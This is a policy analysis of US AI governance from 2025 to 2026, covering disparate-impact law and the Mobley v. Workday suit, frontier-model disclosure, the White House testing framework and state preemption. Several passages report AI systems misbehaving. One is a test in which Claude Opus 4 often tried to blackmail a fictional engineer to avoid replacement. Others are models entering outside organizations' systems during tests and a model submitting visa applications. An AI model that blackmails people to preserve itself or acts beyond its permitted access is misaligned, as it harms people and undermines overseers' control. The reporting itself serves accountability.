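Claims about biased software usually rest on disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court first accepted the theory in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

Under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. A screening tool that passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another falls below that threshold, because the second group's rate is about 67 percent of the first's.

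A pass-rate ratio of 0.67 does not prove that the employer broke the law, in part because the gap could be due to chance. If the tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of passing, a gap of 20 or more passes between two groups of 100 would occur less than 1% of the time. If each group had only ten applicants, and six passed in one and four in the other, the ratio would also be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

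Even a gap too large for chance only begins the case, which has three steps:

1. The applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the tool measures skills that predict good work, the employer may win at this point.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer's needs.

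In the example, the applicants might find that the tool deducts points for gaps in employment, and that these deductions don't help predict performance. If removing them raised the second group's passes from 40 to 52, the ratio would rise to 0.87. An employer who refused to remove them would have trouble defending the tool. But the applicants would need the tool's data and probably an expert to discover this.

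### The April 2025 order

Trump attacked disparate impact directly in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 23 April 2025. The order told every agency to "deprioritize" enforcement of disparate-impact rules and to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on the theory. It also told the Attorney General to look for ways to challenge state laws that use the theory.

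Trump argued that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different results, and so pushes businesses to balance their staff by race. The first claim describes the law poorly, since employers can defend a practice they need. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* adds that proving a less discriminatory alternative can be complicated and expensive for the people suing.

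The concern about race-conscious decisions is more serious. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam after almost all the top scorers turned out to be white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit but had not properly checked whether the exam was job-related or whether a better one existed. An employer who changes a hiring tool solely because of its racial results could face a similar suit from applicants who lose out.

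That ruling doesn't make disparate impact unconstitutional, though Justice Antonin Scalia suggested in a separate opinion that it might be. In 2015 the court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because a statistical gap alone does not establish liability. An employer can also avoid much of New Haven's problem by testing a tool and its alternatives before using it on real applicants.

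Trump could not repeal a statute by executive order, but he had more control over regulations and enforcement. Individuals and state attorneys general can still bring disparate-impact claims over jobs, housing and lending, according to The Leadership Conference.

| Area | What the administration did | Who can still bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The EEOC closed investigations based only on disparate impact | Applicants and employees |
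| Programs that receive federal money | The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules in December 2025 | Nobody privately, because of a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |
| Lending | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop the theory from its lending rules | Borrowers, though such a rule would make their cases harder |
| Housing | Trump told the housing department to review its pending cases | Tenants and buyers |

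The clearest loss of protection is in programs that receive federal money, because only the government could enforce the rules that changed. In employment, the EEOC's withdrawal matters most to people who can't find a lawyer or don't suspect that software rejected them. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have since written disparate impact into state law.

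Agencies had also taken down some of their advice. The Leadership Conference lists the EEOC's 2023 document on testing hiring software for unequal effects and the housing department's 2024 guidance on screening tenants that the 2023 order had called for. Removing these documents changed nobody's legal rights, as defenders say, but landlords and employers lost an official explanation of how to check their software.

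### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

In June 2026 the administration took up the 1978 guidelines behind the four-fifths figure. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, had asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional, and the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) said it was not. The office left room for some disparate-impact claims but read Title VII narrowly. Under its reading, people who sue must show from the start that the employer's practice itself caused the disparity. They must also offer specific evidence of an alternative that would work equally well.

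Those conditions would be particularly hard to meet in a case about software. Applicants usually learn how a program works only after a judge lets their case proceed and orders the company to hand over records. If judges required strong proof of causation before then, many applicants would lose because they couldn't get the evidence.

The opinion does not bind judges, and lawyers disagree about which agencies must follow it. Epstein Becker Green, a firm that represents employers, says it binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds every federal agency.

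Employers now have less reason to fear federal enforcement but can still face private suits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. The law firm Reed Smith warned that some might be tempted to scale back four-fifths calculations and similar checks. A legal duty to test would add little expense for a company that already tests, but much more for one that never has or has stopped.

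### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Mobley argues that Workday's tools learned from biased data and could infer his race and age from details such as his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995.

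Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and told HR Dive that they "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. This answers a charge of intentional discrimination better than one of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage a group without identifying who belongs to it.

Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024 but let Mobley try again. That July she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Federal law counts an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting this theory of vendor liability, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

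Lin illustrated the need for the theory with a software company that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. The employers would have no intent to discriminate, so unless the law covered the software company, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also said the theory does not make a spreadsheet's maker liable when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

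In the same ruling she dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, reasoning that even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, knowledge alone was not intent. Without the disparate impact theory, none of Mobley's federal claims would have survived. That is a serious problem for anyone who argues both that existing law is enough and that the government should abandon disparate impact.

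On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, a step for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.

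In June she ruled that Workday could face claims under California law from applicants in other states, because it allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

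In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the suit as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked her to break up the age group. It argued that each employer configures the tools differently and makes its own decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants may have to sue individually, which few could afford to do over a single rejection.

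Workday also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is "no evidence" that its AI features ever scored, sorted or screened them. That may be a good reason to remove them from the case, but it is also close to the critics' complaint, since these people applied through Workday and still can't show whether an algorithm was used to evaluate them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the records from the company and others don't include it.

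Another of its arguments is weaker than it looks, because rejection is the normal result of applying for a job. The applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*: 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Detecting bias would require comparing how often each group passed, which statements from rejected applicants can't show.

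Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools produce unequal results, whether they caused his rejections, or whether employers needed them. Lin's ruling on vendor liability assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, so Workday can still contest the facts. The case shows that a person can sue an AI company under existing law, but that such a suit can take years without an agency's help.

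### What an audit can miss

Regular bias audits are an alternative to waiting for a lawsuit, but a tool can pass one and still discriminate. Sellers cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can look fair in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants, among others. This could happen if gaps in different jobs cancel out. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. Across both jobs, it passes half of each group. An auditor who looked only at the totals would calculate a perfect ratio of 1, even though the ratio for office jobs was still 0.67, as before.

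This weakens the defenders' case if they rely on companies to test themselves. It should also concern critics who want compulsory audits, because a badly designed audit could certify an unfair company as fair.

An audit of software alone also doesn't compare it with the people it replaces. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* concedes that a tool that measures skills accurately might be preferable to a recruiter who relies on stereotypes or favors friends of friends. If an employer's recruiters had passed 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, a tool that passed 60 and 40 would be an improvement. The employer might still have to replace the tool with something fairer, but banning it and returning to the recruiters would widen the gap.

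### What would settle the question

Higher courts could settle much of the legal dispute. An appeals court could decide whether a software company can be an employer's agent, and the Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement over older job applicants and decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. If the Court ruled it unconstitutional, existing federal law would no longer reach most of the discrimination that worries civil-rights groups. Even if disparate-impact liability survives, Banks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that current doctrine is poorly equipped for the ways AI may reinforce inequality between groups.

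Court rulings would not show how common algorithmic discrimination in hiring is. To measure that, researchers would need to compare, job by job, how often applicants from each group pass screening at employers that use a screening tool and at similar employers that don't. Workday's customers include both kinds of employer, so its records could support such a study if someone added the applicants' race, sex and age.

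Researchers could test the critics' claim about hidden algorithms differently, using the notices that some states are beginning to require when software influenced a company's decision about someone. They could count how many people who receive a notice challenge the result, and how often the company then finds a mistake. If notice leads to few successful challenges, and independent checks find few gaps that employers can't justify, the defenders will have a good case that special rules for AI mostly add cost.

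## Do frontier developers disclose enough without a reporting duty?

Defenders of the revocation can similarly argue that the country lost little when it stopped requiring frontier developers to report, because the leading ones already publish many of their safety tests and let the government try models before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives this some support. It compares state bills on frontier AI and finds that the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law, while the strictest failed. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), adds that standards shaped by practitioners adapt as the technology changes, whereas a licensing system would tend to protect large companies from new competitors.

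Critics answer that a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to leave out and when to publish, and that outsiders can't check what it discloses. They expect voluntary disclosure to fail when a company has the most to hide. After the security incidents of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold asked for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about the models that companies use internally.

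The two sides often mean disclosure to different audiences, the public or the government. The required reports, which ended in January 2025, went to the government in confidence. A company could brief officials months before releasing a model and tell the public nothing, or it could publish a long and honest safety report on release day without having given officials time to prepare.

### Safety reports since the revocation

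When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on how they tested it and what they found. Some of these reports are frank. In May 2025, four months after the revocation, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also said it had applied stricter safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The 2023 order had required companies to give this kind of information to the government, and Anthropic made it public.

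Other reports were published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Google's explanation is weak, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. OpenAI's is more reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no new dangers, but without a report, outsiders had to rely on the company's claim.

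All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A framework describes what a company intends to do, but doesn't oblige it to publish each model's test results by a certain date. The old federal duty would not have solved this problem either, because companies reported in confidence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they built their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

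The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers added harder questions and new companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The index also measures openness in general, so a high score like IBM's is weak evidence of how a developer would handle a dangerous test result. Companies were especially secretive about the computation they used for training, so outsiders often can't tell which models would have crossed the 2023 order's reporting threshold.

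### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents, and to whom

In the summer of 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a July incident by early August, when Meta became the third major developer to report one. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and Google confirmed its own in September. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident in August.

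This record helps the defenders' case. Four rivals admitted embarrassing failures, most of them within weeks, although no AI-specific federal rule required it. California law did already require developers to report some serious incidents to the state. The old federal duty might have been slower, since the proposed quarterly schedule could have let a company wait until October to report a July incident.

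But incidents like these are unusually hard to hide, because each had a victim outside the company who might have noticed the intrusion and made it public. If a developer finds in its own laboratory that a model can help design a pathogen, outsiders have no reason to suspect it. The summer's disclosures are therefore weak evidence about whether developers disclose the results that most worried safety groups.

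A later case raised doubts about speed as well. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that on 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May. A department official said that staff had processed none of them and that no agency system was compromised. Still, the department learned of the first application more than four months after it arrived. It is not clear when Anthropic found out, so the delay may have come from poor monitoring rather than reluctance to report. A reporting duty would do little about poor monitoring unless it also required companies to look for incidents. Anthropic published its own account the next day without naming the systems involved.

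Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House responded on 9 October by announcing that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and fix the problems. The White House's AI task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The Trump administration had thus announced a version of the compulsory reporting by frontier developers that Trump had ended less than two years earlier. However, the new duty covers incidents only after they happen, and the statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement.

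### Outside evaluators

Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to answer the complaint that nobody could check what they disclosed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

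OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These arrangements go further than the 2023 order in one respect. Under the order, officials read what companies wrote about themselves, while an evaluator inside a company may notice something the company left out. The evaluator's report can still be useful if redactions cover only such things as trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Delay is a bigger concern, because even an unredacted warning can't help anyone prepare for a model's release if it arrives afterward.

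The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms. The agreements don't cover other developers, including xAI, which had one of the lowest transparency scores. Evaluators can strengthen the case for voluntary disclosure at companies that already disclose a fair amount, but not at the companies outsiders know least about.

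### The "de facto" licensing system

The administration meanwhile found other ways to learn about new models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner says it is unclear which models the system covers, who may read its rules, and whether a company in it may still share models with foreign governments.

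Officials began to change course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding flaws in software, in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the government's testing center, CAISI, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

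On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
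3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The same section of Trump's order also says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and considers the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that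 "a license will no longer be required" to share it with them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* objected that his letter did not explain why the government had used such a blunt measure. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress in August, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic.

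Conner works for a liberal think tank that opposes Trump, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the author recalls predicting in early June that the voluntary program would become involuntary. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*) that the system looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. By late June some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

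Conner's term "licensing" is fair for these two companies in the summer of 2026. Just Security points out that the president could not have created a compulsory permit without a supporting statute, and the June order cites none. But Commerce was using export-control law, which is separate from the order, and for about two weeks Anthropic needed a license to share Mythos 5 with those partners if they were foreign or employed foreigners. It is harder to say whether the term fits later releases, because officials have kept the rules secret.

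### What the government regained

Unlike the 2023 order, the framework gives officials access to the model itself. If a company's tests missed a dangerous ability, its written report would have missed it too, but government testers might find it.

| | 2023 reporting duty | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary on paper |
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Closed models that a classified test of cyber abilities identifies |
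| What the government gets | Answers about training plans, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Timing | Not tied to release | Up to 30 days before other early users |
| What the public can read | The rules, but not companies' answers | The June order, but not the framework or the results |

A capability test is also a better guide to danger than an amount of computation. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that a company may find a way to train an equally capable model with less computation, or make a finished model more dangerous by training it further on particular tasks. It says a computing threshold still has some use, because a company knows how much computation it will use before training starts. The old duty could therefore alert officials to a model that didn't exist yet, whereas the framework only applies once there is something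 to test.

The larger gap is that Trump's June order decides which models are covered based on their cyber abilities, not other dangers. Suppose a company trains a model that is mediocre at finding software flaws but very good at designing viruses that infect people. The 2023 order would have required the company to give the government the results of any tests for biological weapons, if the model was large enough. The June order gives no clear basis for covering that model. CAISI might still test it if the company has an agreement. The unpublished framework may also be broader, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its definition refers to national security risks generally. According to the same report, the framework leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined and excludes open models, which anyone can download. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding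 open models. Excluding them is strange, because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have copies.

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concluded from leaked details that the framework did not seem to address many of the main AI safety concerns. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes a shift from safety, such as keeping a model's behavior in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

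Few large developers seem likely to decline after June 2026, but a company that expects officials to block its release if they dislike what they see has a reason to show them less. The 2023 order gave officials no power to stop a release, so companies risked less by answering honestly. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that an administration could use its power over releases to extract concessions, including limits on speech. From the left, Conner's August article similarly suggests that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

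Safety groups have regained much of the early warning they wanted about cyberattacks, at least from the largest American companies that keep their models closed. They have regained much less on biological weapons and loss of control, and nothing certain about companies' future training plans. Congress has not written any of the framework into law, so the next president could end it as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement.

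### What the public may learn

The public has gained almost nothing from the government's new access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August and planned to give details only to participants. Smaller developers complained, and critics told Nolan that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor reported that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. If so, secrecy would also reduce what the government learns.

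Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. National security justifies withholding part of it, because a published benchmark could help a developer train a model to pass, or show an attacker which abilities the government can't yet measure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted this but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) likewise asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, while acknowledging that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

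Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, had already sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it wants the text of the AI testing framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. The group narrowed its request that month in an agreement with the government, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

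On 30 October the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) shows from the list that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared to use a model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were clearing early users more than a month before they finished the framework. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

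Companies' reports under Biden were confidential too, but anyone could read the rules in the Federal Register and comment on them. The public has also lost CAISI's reports on models. Officials told the center in June to pause the reports while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. As the government learned more about frontier models, everyone else came to depend more on what the companies and their chosen evaluators published.

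### Evidence that could decide between the two answers

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of what developers knew with what they published. For every major model released since January 2025, a congressional committee or an inspector general with the right clearances could list the dangerous abilities that company or government testers found before release, then check whether and when each one appeared in the company's safety report. If the reports left out little of importance, the defenders would be largely right that losing the duty did little harm. The comparison would have to include xAI, Meta and developers of open models, because a good result for Anthropic and OpenAI alone would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

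To assess an incident, investigators would need to know when it happened, when the company discovered it, when it told the victim, and when it told the government. Current accounts usually give only one or two of these dates, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was slow to notice the visa applications or slow to report them. A long delay before discovery would show a need for better monitoring, and a long delay after discovery would support a legal deadline for reporting.

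California may produce some of this evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the state's approach as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies gain the means to check their claims. Federal officials could contribute by publishing the seven-page framework with the sensitive parts removed. That would show what the government asks companies, though not whether they tell the truth.

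## Can states legislate where Washington has withdrawn?

A Republican White House and Congress were unlikely to replace the protections that Trump had revoked, so many critics turned to the states. States can regulate AI as they regulate other products and business practices, unless federal law preempts their rules. The revocation did not change state law, so Trump's allies asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI. When Congress refused, Trump tried to achieve part of that goal by executive order.

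### One national rule or fifty

Trump made his fullest case for a single national rule in his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. He also argued that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with foreign adversaries. He did not estimate how much state laws slow companies down.

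The argument about cost and borders is stronger for frontier models than for most other AI. A developer can't sensibly train one model for Ohio and another for California. If California requires a safety test, the developer will probably run it on the model that everyone uses, and voters in Ohio will have had no say. Employers, by contrast, already follow different state rules on wages and discrimination, and a software company can switch off a feature in one state. Complying with state laws would also be less of a burden than following 50 different sets of rules if states copy one another's laws or companies follow the strictest one everywhere.

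The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates", meaning laws like Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. On that view, the disclosure laws that AI safety groups favor are more acceptable than the anti-discrimination laws that civil-rights groups favor.

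Trump also attacked the Colorado law, which the AI company xAI has since challenged in court. He wrote that it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. If two hiring tools predict performance equally well, an employer doesn't falsify anything by picking the one with less unequal results. His objection is stronger if the employer must accept a less accurate tool to narrow the gap.

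Critics reply that states must act because nobody else will. Maya Wiley, head of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said in a joint response published by the Lawyers' Committee that civil-rights advocates would not accept a block on state and local rules "while there are no federal safeguards to speak of". Her statement overlooked existing civil-rights statutes, but there were few federal rules written for AI in the private sector.

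Washington has since resumed some oversight of frontier models. The White House began testing some of them before release in 2026 and in October told companies to report security incidents. It then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Washington has done nothing similar for people turned down by a landlord's or employer's software, so the case for state action is now stronger on discrimination than on safety. But the next president could drop the new safety measures.

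### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

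Opponents of the moratorium on state AI enforcement included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reported. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes objections from both the conservative Heritage Foundation and The Leadership Conference. Heritage warned that the moratorium could undermine state legislatures' role in protecting children and working families, while The Leadership Conference objected that the Senate was using broadband funding as a "bargaining chip".

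Defenders of the ban could answer that ordinary laws on negligence and discrimination would still apply to AI. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) argued in its letter to the Senate that those laws would often be unusable, because regulators could not learn enough about how a system worked to enforce them. Rejected applicants who suspect biased software face the same problem.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who championed the ban, tried to save it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent who feared it would weaken state protections for children and consumers' privacy. The deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. It collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

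The 99-1 vote makes opposition to the ban look more uniform than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear that it would fail. The senators who opposed it did not all want federal AI regulation or agree about which state laws mattered. Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars when she explained the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She did not mention biased hiring software or dangerous frontier models.

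### Who signed with whom

Civil-rights and AI safety groups both opposed the moratorium, but the best-known groups on each side mostly campaigned through separate letters. In June 2025, The Leadership Conference led a letter signed by more than 50 organizations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The letter cited algorithmic discrimination as a reason to let states act. In May, Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, and three groups concerned with children and young people had helped lead a different letter from 77 organizations. One of the three, Common Sense Media (2025), published it.

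Demand Progress assembled the broadest coalitions. Its May letter to the House had more than 140 signers, including tech workers, teachers and artists, according to the group's *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). The letter combined the civil-rights and AI safety arguments in a sentence that EPIC (2025) quoted when it joined: without federal legislation, millions of people were vulnerable to discrimination and everyone faced "unpredictable safety risks".

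Labor was closer to the civil-rights side. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) wrote to senators on letterhead that lists the Service Employees International Union beside the National Urban League and UnidosUS. Demand Progress reported in *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) that unions also joined parents' groups and environmentalists in a letter from more than 250 organizations in November 2025.

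By September 2026, the separation between civil-rights and AI safety groups was clearer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organizations sent the Senate a letter asking for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The signers include AI safety, consumer and good-government groups, but no union or major civil-rights organization. The letter concerns catastrophic risk and does not mention discrimination.

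Consumer and good-government groups connect the two campaigns. Public Citizen signed both the civil-rights letter of 2025 and the safety letter of 2026, and the political arm of Demand Progress signed the safety letter. The alliance was easiest to maintain in 2025, when Congress threatened every state AI law at once and the groups only had to agree on stopping it. When they write a letter about what a federal law should contain, they have to choose whose harms to include.

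### From the defense bill to the December order

On 19 November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were again trying to block enforcement of state AI laws. They were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress passed the bill in December without the ban. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the bill's provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI.

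On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He presented it as a continuation of the revocation, which he mistakenly attributed to his replacement order of 23 January. He gave officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to cover laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures.
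- States on the list would lose access to some leftover federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to determine whether they could put similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deception does so.

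Suppose an agency adopts such a condition, and a state with a listed law on hiring software wants a three-year grant from that agency. The state would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the law for those three years. It wouldn't have to repeal the law, but its officials couldn't use it to protect workers during that time.

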